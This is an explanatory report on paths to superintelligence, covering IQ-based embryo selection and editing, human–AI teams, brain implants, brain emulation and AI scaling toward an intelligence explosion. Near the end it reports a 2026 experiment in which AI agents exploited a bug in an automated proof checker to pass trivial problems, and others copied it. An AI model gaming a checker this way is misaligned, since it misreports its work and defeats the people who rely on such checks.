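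This correction is standard and largely explains how Herasight could exceed Gusev's maximum, which also came from imperfect tests. The company's secrecy about how it built the score is a more serious problem. One of the paper's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting it for that reason. The journal's editors accepted it but acknowledged that outsiders could not verify the score's accuracy. Lin and colleagues had found a larger drop in accuracy among siblings in another dataset in 2025. According to *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy*, the Wall Street Journal also gave lower figures that year, reporting that current models explain 5% to 10% of cognitive differences and might add 3 or 4 points.

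Nucleus, a competitor, released new models in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the best and worst of ten embryos would differ by 14.3 points. The best embryo's expected advantage over an average one is half that, or 7.2 points, though parents might mistake the larger figure for the benefit of the service.

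Even if that figure is right, and siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, more than one selected child in five would score below the average for the couple's possible children. The National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, concluded in September that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. All of these estimates come from people who were not selected as embryos, and no study has yet followed selected embryos to adulthood.

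### Stronger genetic methods

Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205, because he thinks people alive today cannot solve the philosophical problems of building AGI safely in the time available. He starts from a genetic score that explains over 12% of the variation in IQ, which means its correlation with IQ is about a third. Selecting genomes 10 standard deviations above average on that score would therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. At the same correlation, average parents would need 21 standard deviations of selection to have a child seven above average. Choosing one embryo from a thousand gives only 3.2 standard deviations among siblings, so he needs a different kind of method.

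**Laboratory-made eggs and sperm.** Researchers can turn a skin or blood cell into a stem cell, and hope to turn human stem cells into eggs and sperm. The number of eggs a clinic can collect would then no longer limit the number of embryos. At a prediction accuracy of 0.4, though, choosing from 100 embryos instead of 10 adds only about 3 IQ points. The more important benefit is that these cells would make repeated selection possible.

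**Repeated selection.** *Iterated embryo selection* would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up. A laboratory would create embryos, choose the best, make eggs and sperm from their cells, and cross these to create the next embryos. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add less than 65 IQ points with perfect accuracy, because returns diminish. The laboratory would need embryos from several unrelated couples to avoid inbreeding, so the final child would have many genetic great-grandparents. Its genetic parents would be embryos that were never born. Benson-Tilsen prefers to skip the embryos by making cells in a dish go through meiosis, the division that shuffles chromosomes and halves their number. If somebody develops a way to do this and keep the cells growing, he thinks more than 10 standard deviations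 of selection would cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months.

**Chromosome selection.** Even the best embryo has some poor chromosomes among its 46. Selecting each chromosome separately avoids this. If all 46 contribute equally to the spread among siblings, which has standard deviation σ, each has a standard deviation of σ/√46. Choosing the best of ten versions of each chromosome then gains 46 × 1.54 × σ/√46, which is √46, or 6.8, times as much as choosing the best of ten whole embryos. At accuracy 0.4, that is about 31 points instead of 4.6.

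**Editing embryos.** Editing could add variants that neither parent has, but it requires more knowledge than selecting among embryos. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a genetic score can help predict intelligence by using a harmless variant as a marker for a nearby one that affects the brain. Editing the marker would have no effect, so an editor has to identify the variant that does, and then repeat this for hundreds of others. If each successful edit added 0.2 IQ points, a 50-point gain would take 250 edits, and each edit risks damaging DNA elsewhere.

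**Editing genes in adult brains** is one of the few biological proposals that could help people who are already alive. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain in intelligence is two or three standard deviations. Gene editors would reach only some brain cells, many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood, and the best periods for learning, in childhood, have passed. He also discusses transplanting more than 100 million neurons, or giving adults signalling molecules that might restore childlike learning. He says he hasn't looked into the second idea enough to know whether it makes sense.

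None of these methods is close to producing a cleverer person:

| Method | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing among IVF embryos | On sale in the United States |
| Laboratory-made eggs and sperm | Births in mice; human egg-like cells from skin-cell nuclei in 2025, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes |
| Repeated selection | No publicly known human use; embryo-based versions depend on laboratory-made eggs and sperm |
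| Chromosome selection | A proposal; scientists can transfer single chromosomes between cells, but not assemble a chosen human set |
| Editing embryos | Three children in China with edits to one gene, meant to prevent HIV infection; none for intelligence |
| Editing adult brains for intelligence | A proposal |

Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks that help determine which genes are active. Sperm and eggs carry different marks, and an embryo needs both sets to develop properly. After months in a dish, a cell may have the wrong marks even if its genome is excellent. In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's team made eggs from male mice's cells, but only 7 of the 630 resulting embryos became pups. Hayashi said in 2025 that viable lab-grown human eggs and sperm were about seven years away.

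### What could fail

A genetic score is based on data from people within the normal range of intelligence, but the strong methods would use it far outside that range. The score assumes that each helpful variant adds the same amount however many others are present. Farm animals give this assumption some support. In a 2014 study, Zuidhof and colleagues raised several strains of chicken on the same feed, and a modern strain weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as one from 1957. Breeding had pushed growth far beyond its original range, but it also left many modern birds with leg and heart problems. Breeders can check growth by weighing the birds, whereas no existing test could confirm that a person had an IQ of 205. Researchers might therefore not notice if the score stopped predicting intelligence beyond an IQ of 150.

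Many genes also have several effects, which geneticists call pleiotropy. The evidence on ordinary variation is fairly reassuring. Herasight compared its score with 20 psychological traits in American children and found that higher scores mostly went with better outcomes, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, and with no increase in autistic symptoms. But a variant that is harmless in ordinary combinations could still do damage alongside thousands of others that have never occurred together naturally.

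Gusev describes a stranger result, from Young and colleagues in 2022. Genetic variants that went with higher IQ in children who inherited them tended to go with lower IQ in the family when parents had them but did not pass them on. The correlation was −0.59. Bias in who volunteers for studies could produce a negative correlation, but when the researchers simulated it, they got only −0.26. Gusev thinks the scores probably contain confounding that nobody understands yet, which could affect more than one generation. He does not conclude that the genes really work in opposite directions.

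Accuracy also depends on ancestry, because most of the data come from people of European descent. Herasight's score kept about 66% of its effect among African Americans, so a 7.3-point gain would shrink to about 4.8.

### The twenty-year delay

A child from an embryo transferred this month would be born in about September 2027 and turn 25, a typical age for starting serious research, in 2052. A prodigy might start several years earlier. Benson-Tilsen accepts that the delay is a drawback but thinks there is probably enough time.

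The delay applies to every later improvement too. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a list of projects for funders, notes that genetic methods help only future children and are harder to improve by repeated trials than engineering methods. Engelbart wanted a loop in which each gain speeds up the search for another. If researchers waited to see how well one group of children could think before designing the next, each cycle of that loop would take about two decades. Genetics could continue to advance in the meantime, but researchers would have to rely on their ordinary brains or on AI.

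### How close the best case comes

Raising an average child's IQ by 7 points moves the child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, which is not superintelligence. Raising it by 50 points gives an IQ of 150. About 3.5 million people alive today should have an IQ at least that high, so even this gain stays within the existing human range.

On a normal curve, the IQ of 205 that Benson-Tilsen discusses would occur about once in 780 billion people, several times the number who have ever lived. Someone with that IQ might do intellectual work that nobody else can, and so come close to meeting Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence when compared with unenhanced people. Bostrom thought that biological enhancement could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence.

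One person still could not meet the stricter definitions. The *Statement on Superintelligence* and the top level of the Levels of AGI framework both require beating the best specialist at nearly every task, and nobody could learn every specialism in one lifetime. To match the output of twenty thousand experts over ten years, as the Genewein team's definition requires, one person would have to be about twenty thousand times as productive as each of them. The Sanders–Casar bill would not apply to a human being, however intelligent.

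Thousands of people with biologically enhanced intelligence, working together, are the best biological candidate for superintelligence. They could count as a collective superintelligence if they far outperformed every existing research community. But they would still have to sleep, communicate in words and train their successors from birth.

### Objections, replies and the law

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) said in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening is not ready for clinical use. The full opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), concerns disease and rules out selecting for traits such as intelligence as beyond the scope of reproductive medicine. One of ASRM's reasons for opposing clinical use is that many IVF cycles produce too few embryos for a ranking to matter, and couples may go through extra cycles in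 search of a better embryo. Supporters reply that parents already having IVF must choose an embryo anyway and may as well use the available information. ASRM accepts that patients' choices deserve respect but does not think this justifies selling an unproven test.

Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, objects to parents picking the embryo they find most genetically acceptable. The usual reply is that governments in the twentieth century sterilised people by force, whereas these parents decide for themselves. The philosopher Julian Savulescu went further in 2001 and argued that parents have a moral reason to choose the child likely to have the best life. The distinction between coercion and choice is important, but it doesn't answer every objection. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies like Herasight pressure parents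 to help their children compete from the first moments of life. If most families in a school used the service, a couple who refused might feel that they had let their child down.

Cost makes this worse, since some parents spend up to $50,000 on these tests. D'Agostino warns in *Optimized Offspring* (2026) that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Public funding could reduce the gap, as it does for IVF in some countries, but it would do less for people whose ancestry makes the scores inaccurate.

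A child also cannot consent to any of these methods. Nobody consents to their genes, but that reply is weaker for editing and repeated selection, because the child rather than the parents would bear most of the risk of an experiment. ASRM also worries that parents might push a child towards whatever the score predicted, limiting the child's future choices. Benson-Tilsen answers that the same methods could make children unusually healthy, and that the benefits outweigh the risks, which researchers can greatly reduce. No human evidence yet supports that confidence for the strong methods.

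Many Americans are less opposed than the professional bodies. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which 61% were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 people had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. The framing may have influenced them. Gusev points out that a cut-off can make a tiny change look like a cure. If "low IQ" means below 70, moving a child from 69 to 71 removes the label but changes almost nothing else.

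Laws on selecting and editing embryos differ greatly between countries. No US federal law forbids choosing embryos by predicted IQ. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, although some patients have obtained their embryos' data and sent it to American companies. The rules on editing are much tighter. A 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. In the United States, Congress has used annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start such pregnancies. In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who created the first edited children, to three years in prison.

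## Joining people to machines through assistants, implants and brain emulation

Adults can use AI assistants today, whereas a child selected as an embryo needs two decades to grow up. An assistant does part of the thinking but remains separate from the person, and the two communicate in words. Brain implants could make this communication faster, and some developers hope they will eventually join people to AI much more closely. Whole brain emulation would move all of the thinking into a machine, using software that reproduces a particular brain's processing closely enough to behave as that brain would.

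### When a person and an AI do better together

A team can outperform its better member only if the two make different mistakes and somebody can tell whose answer to trust. Suppose a doctor and an AI each examine 100 X-rays and decide whether a bone is broken. In one pairing, each is right 80% of the time. In another, the doctor is right 60% of the time and the AI 90%. In both pairings, an error by one partner makes an error by the other no more or less likely.

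| Out of 100 X-rays | Doctor 80%, AI 80% | Doctor 60%, AI 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 54 |
| Only the doctor right | 16 | 6 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Team's score if the doctor settles 75% of disagreements correctly | 88 | 85.5 |
| Better partner's score alone | 80 | 90 |

The equal partners disagree on 32 X-rays. If the doctor tossed a coin each time, the team would score 80, the same as either alone, but a doctor who settles three-quarters of the disagreements correctly raises the score to 88. In the unequal pairing, settling three-quarters correctly would leave the team worse than the AI alone. The doctor would have to settle more than 36 of the 42 disagreements (86%) correctly to improve on the AI's score.

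*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two partners alone. The team did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the better partner, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in over 95% of these systems.

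Two of the experiments used the same design and equally accurate AIs. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the team 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the team only 69%. If their mistakes on the reviews were independent, at least one partner was right about 88% of the time, so the team often rejected a correct answer. Designers often show the AI's confidence or an explanation to help people choose, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference. Teams did better at creating things, such as texts and images, than at choosing among fixed options, though even there their average gain over the better partner was not statistically significant.

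Those results are early, since most of the experiments predate capable chatbots. In a randomised trial that Bean and colleagues published in 2026, 1,298 British adults read short medical scenarios and tried to work out what was wrong. Language models from 2024 named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenarios. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Many users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answer.

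Other recent experiments looked at professionals. In 2025 Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 Procter & Gamble employees and found that one person with an AI did about as well as two people without one. The same year, METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools did speed programmers up, but METR distrusted the estimate because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Neither group tested the AI alone, so these experiments can't show whether people still improve on what the AI does by itself.

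### What happened to human–computer chess teams

Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a 1998 chess match in León in which both could consult computer programs. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without them. He later wrote that the programs had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. They ran several chess programs on three ordinary machines and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov attributed their success to a better process for working with the programs. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, so a person could still improve on a program's play at least eight years later.

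That advantage has since almost disappeared. Players in international correspondence chess can use programs and have days to think about each move, so it is a good test of what a careful person can add. Nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. The players still choose which program to run and which lines to examine for longer, but these choices rarely win a game against someone doing the same.

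In most work, unlike chess, somebody must first decide what counts as success. A homeowner who asks an AI for a house plan will know things about the family that the AI doesn't, and may change their mind after seeing a draft. People could keep supplying goals in this way long after they have stopped improving the plans. They would then be directing a superintelligent machine, and whether human and machine together count as amplified human intelligence would depend largely on how that term is defined.

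### From electrode to word

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe an implant that lets a paralysed man communicate. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and other people could hardly understand his speech. The system turns his attempts to speak into text in several steps:

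1. Four arrays of 64 electrodes, in the part of the brain that controls speech movements, pick up small voltage changes, including the firing of individual neurons.
2. A computer condenses the signals into a series of measurements of neural activity.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these measurements to estimate the probability of each English speech sound.
4. A language model finds the most likely sequence of words, from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
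5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on the man's own can read them aloud.

The system needs the language model because the signals are noisy. If the network can't tell a "p" from a "b", the rest of the sentence may show whether the word is "pear" or "bear". The drawback is that errors come out as fluent English. The man rated one sentence about somebody "creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct".

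He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the cables and start the computers, and he could then run the system himself for up to 19 hours. He communicated nearly two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct. Card and colleagues also report word accuracy above 99%, but that was when he read prompted sentences aloud at only 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, he reached 50 a minute with 96.5% accuracy.

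Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced a higher speed on 28 October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with about one word in 17 wrong. In *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, 江流川 (2026) points out that academic teams had reached similar speeds in 2023 and that Neuralink has not said whether 75 was an average or a peak.

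| Team | Electrodes | Words a minute | Word errors | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 128 used for speech | 62 | 23.8% | Prompted sentences |
| UC San Francisco, 2023 | 253, on the brain's surface | 78 | About 25% | Prompted sentences, smaller vocabulary |
| Card and colleagues, prompted | 256 | 50 | 3.5% | Silent speech |
| Card and colleagues, at home | 256 | 56 | Not measured directly | The user's own sentences over many months |
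| Neuralink, 2026 | 1,024 on its standard chip | 75 | 5.8% | One participant, first week, test unspecified |

Ordinary conversation is about 150 words a minute. Brain implants have improved far more in accuracy than in speed since 2023, and the device with the most electrodes is not clearly the fastest. These comparisons are rough because the participants had different illnesses and took different tests. People who cannot speak but can imagine moving their fingers may prefer to type. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that let one user type 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

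Neuralink's chip and a device from its competitor Paradromics sit entirely under the skin, without the cables that Card's participant needs. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant had used the device to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. Each of the older arrays that Card's team used has at most about 100 electrodes (Scientific American, *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*), so surgeons have to implant several to approach Neuralink's count.

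Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to reach much more of the brain without putting electrodes into it. Its researchers told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, that they would start with ultrasound, which can pass through many centimetres of tissue and show details a tenth of a millimetre across. Existing ultrasound methods detect neural activity through changes in blood volume. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts the resulting delay at one to two seconds, long enough to say two to five words at 150 words a minute. Merge wants to add proteins to neurons that would report their activity to the ultrasound more directly. Gene therapy would presumably have to deliver these proteins, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. The company has raised $252 million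 and expects the work to take many years.

### The ten-bit bottleneck

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, whatever they are doing. They give the example of a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is 10 keystrokes a second at five characters a word. A random choice among 27 keys would carry 4.75 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. At that rate, everything a person could type in 70 years of 16-hour days would fit into 2 gigabytes.

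The New York Times (2024) reports that Zheng expected champion video-game players to be faster. They press keys very quickly but have fewer to choose from, and their rate was also about 10 bits a second. The senses take in far more. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* repeats the calculation for one eye, where 6 million light-sensitive cone cells each produce about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion together. Meister told The Transmitter that the ratio between the two rates, about 100 million to one, is "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

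If the limit lies in the brain, a faster link would not help a healthy person much. By the typist's measure, Neuralink's 75 words a minute are about 6 bits a second and ordinary speech is about 12. Implants that control a cursor are close to the same limit. Researchers test these implants by asking the user to click squares in a grid, and a correct choice among 1,024 squares counts as 10 bits. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one Neuralink participant exceeded 10 bits a second within a week, compared with 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse. The man in Card's study reached 2.9 bits a second, using electrodes in a part of the brain that mainly controls speech.

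One reply is that Zheng and Meister measured people who had to act through their bodies. Thoughts might run much faster inside the head, and a deeper link could read them before they became speech or movement. The best evidence against this comes from tasks that need little movement, such as memorising long lists of digits, in which people still take in no more than about 10 bits a second. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) nevertheless leaves open whether a faster inner stream exists. An implant user who composed sensible text at several times the speed of speech would show that it does, but no implant user has done this.

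Another objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious processes such as walking. In *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), a summary from Case Western Reserve University, the neuroscientist Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but says that unconscious processes might have much higher rates. An implant that tapped those processes could give somebody excellent control of a robotic leg, but it is hard to see how it would help them think.

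Jiang also distinguishes how much data a device can record from how much a person can express. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits a second for its implant. The company obtained that figure by playing sounds to sheep and identifying the sounds from their brain activity, so it measures how well the device reads a brain, not how fast a person could express ideas. An implant may detect a word its user considered and rejected, so someone still has to confirm which words the user wants to send, and that takes time however many electrodes there are.

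Sending data into the brain has similar problems. The eyes already deliver far more data than people can use. Vinge estimated in 1993 that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but he thought adding a new high-speed path to an adult brain would be far harder. He suggested giving animal embryos electrodes so that their brains could grow around them. Skills would also be hard to transfer. Jiang argues that a pianist's brain activity would be little use to somebody else, because it depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and years of correction.

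Even so, ten bits can have large effects if a machine does the remaining work. If an AI prepared 1,000 good designs for a bridge and an engineer could compare them at a glance, choosing one would take about 10 bits. Ashby made the same point with the example of a man who chose a plumber and left his secretary to find the number. The bottleneck limits how much people can tell a machine each second, so any large gain in what a person and a machine can do together would have to come from the machine.

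### Restoring and enhancing

An implant that is life-changing for a paralysed person may be useless to a healthy one. Speaking at 56 words a minute restores conversation for someone who can barely speak, but a healthy person already talks about three times as fast and would gain no speed from the brain surgery. For the same reason, Vinge thought a link of only 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke patients. Current implants help their users at far lower rates.

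Sumner Norman, one of Merge's founders, believes that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", because devices that replace lost abilities will later create new ones. He may be right about the technology, but the medical case for augmentation is weaker, because a healthy person has less to gain and faces the same risk of bleeding, infection or scarring. Merge plans to start with patients and wants a device safe enough for its own founders to use.

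OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) offers another reason for enhancement, which is to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. This could be convenient without making anybody more intelligent. Like the doctor with the X-rays, a person with an implant who asks an AI for help has to know when the answer is wrong.

### How to emulate a brain

Emulation would copy a mind that already works, so it would not require a theory of intelligence. Developers would still need to know which features of neurons matter, capture those features in a scan, turn the scan into a model and run the model.

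With present methods, a scan detailed enough to show every connection requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices a few dozen nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows the nerve fibres from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. People then correct its mistakes. The resulting map is called a connectome.

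In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In 2025 a team led from the Janelia research campus in Virginia released the connectome of a male fly, including the nerve cord that connects the brain to the legs and wings. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films, so they can compare the wiring with what the neurons did.

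The raw images of that cubic millimetre take up about 1.6 petabytes, enough to fill 1,600 one-terabyte drives. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning it the same way would produce about 2 zettabytes and fill 2 billion drives. The finished map would be far smaller. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives about 10¹⁴ synapses for a human brain and 5 bits for the strength of each. Identifying each of the two neurons that a synapse connects takes another 37 bits, because the brain has 86 billion neurons. That makes 79 bits, or about 10 bytes, per synapse, and about 1 petabyte for the whole map. A laboratory that processed the images as it scanned could delete most of them.

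Correcting the map is a bigger obstacle than storing it. People spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting the map of the fly's brain. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, and human neurons are larger and more complicated. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. If all 5,000 did nothing else, they would need about 4,000 years. Software will therefore have to do almost all of the correcting, so progress in emulation depends partly on progress in AI.

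Translation turns the map into rules for how each neuron responds. In the simplest useful model, incoming signals raise or lower a neuron's voltage, some of the voltage leaks away at each step, and the neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and half the voltage leaks away between steps. Inputs of 4 at every step give voltages of 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on, which never reach 10. Inputs of 6 give 6, 9 and 10.5, so the neuron fires on the third step.

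Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, and his colleagues built a model of this kind from the fly connectome in 2024. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons help the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of the model to a simulated body that could walk, groom and feed. Separately built controllers produced the detailed leg movements, so the emulation is less complete than it looks.

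An emulation that updated 10¹⁴ synapses 1,000 times a second, with 10 operations for each update, would need 10¹⁸ operations a second. This is the bottom of the range that Sotala cites for a human brain. The largest supercomputers can already do this many calculations and have enough memory for a 1-petabyte map, though moving the data quickly enough is harder. If an emulation also had to track the chemistry inside each cell, it might need 10²⁵ operations a second, the top of the range.

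In late 2025, scientists from the Allen Institute and Japan ran a model of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Simulating one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds. They generated the wiring from statistics about mouse brains, so the result shows that computers can handle a network of this size, but the model does not reproduce any individual mouse's brain.

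### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Two neurons that excite each other can keep firing for a long time, but if one inhibits the other, the activity may soon stop. A diagram that shows only the connections looks the same in both cases. In flies, software can usually guess from images of a synapse whether it excites or inhibits, but the images show much less about how strongly it acts, how readily each cell fires or which chemicals spread through the tissue rather than across synapses. They also don't show the rules by which connections change. Without those rules, an emulated person might hold a conversation but be unable to remember it the next day.

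The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but they still have no model that reproduces everything the worm does. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time, recorded how the others responded, and found that the responses often differed from what the wiring predicted. Signals that travel outside the synapses explained part of the difference.

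Researchers may be able to infer some of what is missing. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of part of the fly's visual system from its connectome and had a computer adjust the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion. The neurons in the model then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. This worked because the team knew what that part of the brain is for. Nobody can specify the purpose of a whole human brain as precisely. Two sets of strengths that fit the available tests equally well could also belong to people with different memories.

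Better scans could also reduce the guesswork. A method called LICONN, published in 2025, swells brain tissue to about 16 times its original width so that an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. Coloured labels can mark particular proteins in the same sample, which gives some of the chemical information that electron microscope images lack.

### Running a person as software

The first emulation of an ordinary person would have ordinary intelligence, and might well run slower than the original, as the simulated mouse cortex does on Fugaku. It would still be software, so its owner could speed it up and copy it as hardware improved. A computer with 100 times the capacity needed to run it at human speed could run 100 copies at that speed, or perhaps one copy 100 times as fast. The second option is harder because signals would have to travel between the computer's parts 100 times as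 fast.

Either choice could turn a good copy of one capable researcher into a form of superintelligence without anyone finding a better way to think. The copy would count as a machine under the test of whether the system keeps working when the person leaves, because the original brain would have been sliced up for scanning. Whether it kept the researcher's values would depend on what the scan captured and what the copy's owner did with it afterwards.

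## Building superintelligence artificially, and whether improvement feeds on itself

Developers built today's AI by training large networks, mostly on text, rather than by copying a brain. Several companies hope to continue from there to AGI and beyond. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to artificial superintelligence: adding computation and data, finding new ways to build AI, combining many agents, and using AI to improve AI. The fourth is the main reason some people expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly, since each improvement might speed up the next.

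### Four pathways from AGI

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computation. Only this pathway has a long enough record to extrapolate, because models' prediction error has fallen fairly regularly as developers added computation. Extra computation alone doesn't guarantee much. Brute-force search fails even at chess, where engines became strong by learning which lines were worth searching. But developers can also use computation to run more copies of a system or run each copy faster. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

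A new paradigm would replace the current method of pretraining a network, training it further and then freezing it, after which it does not learn from its work as a new employee would. Many researchers are trying to add lasting memory and continual learning to existing designs, which Genewein and colleagues regard as an evolution of the current paradigm. A new paradigm might involve a completely different kind of network, or hardware that works more like neurons. Nobody can forecast when such an idea will appear, though developers would probably look harder for one if scaling stopped working.

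A group of AGIs could also form a collective superintelligence. A company might design one as a fully automated corporation, or one might form without a designer as agents specialised and sold one another services through auctions. The resulting economy could solve problems in ways none of its members understood.

Recursive improvement can take several forms, which Genewein and colleagues compare with the ways humans became more capable. Better code and chip designs resemble genetic change, reusable outputs such as proofs and training examples resemble culture, and specialisation resembles the division of labour. Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is an example of the cultural form. It played against itself, used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen unaided, and trained the network to choose those moves directly. The improved network guided a better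 search, and the cycle repeated without anyone changing the program's design. The rules of the game determined who had won, an advantage that most work lacks.

### Tenfold growth a year, and what could slow it

Effective compute combines the amount of computation developers have with how efficiently they use it. If a new algorithm needs a third as much computation for the same result, a data centre can do what three would have done before. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors:

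- hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar;
- spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times;
- algorithms become about 3 times as efficient.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so somebody who can run one copy of a model today could then run more copies than there are people.

Small errors in the annual rate compound into large ones over ten years. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year, which would double the annual figure and multiply the ten-year total by about a thousand. But spending cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for a decade. If the industry spent $100 billion on hardware this year, it would have to spend about $950 trillion in ten years' time, several times the size of the world economy. Even if spending stays flat, Genewein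 and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that minimum rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

Effective compute is not the same as ability. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. Genewein and colleagues do not rule out either steady or exponential growth in ability, and they list seven frictions that could slow all this down:

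| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers may run out of good human text this decade | Simulations, practice with rewards, models' best outputs |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy may not grow fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient methods |
| Limits of neural networks | Present methods may not reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
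| Harder research | Researchers make the easy discoveries first | Many more artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Models may not be able to form fundamental concepts | Learning from direct experience, or large groups of models |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to measure general ability far above the human level | Tests made by AI, open-ended scientific goals |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition may lead to limits | Commercial and international competition |

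The evaluation problem matters most for self-improvement, because a system that cannot tell better from worse may reinforce its own mistakes. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Some protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Training the next model on the accepted "proofs" would have taught it to cheat.

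### Good's and Chalmers's arguments for an explosion

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines. People would have designed the first such machine, so it should be able to design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in a passage quoted in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). But his premises do not establish how much better each machine would be, or how long it would take to build.

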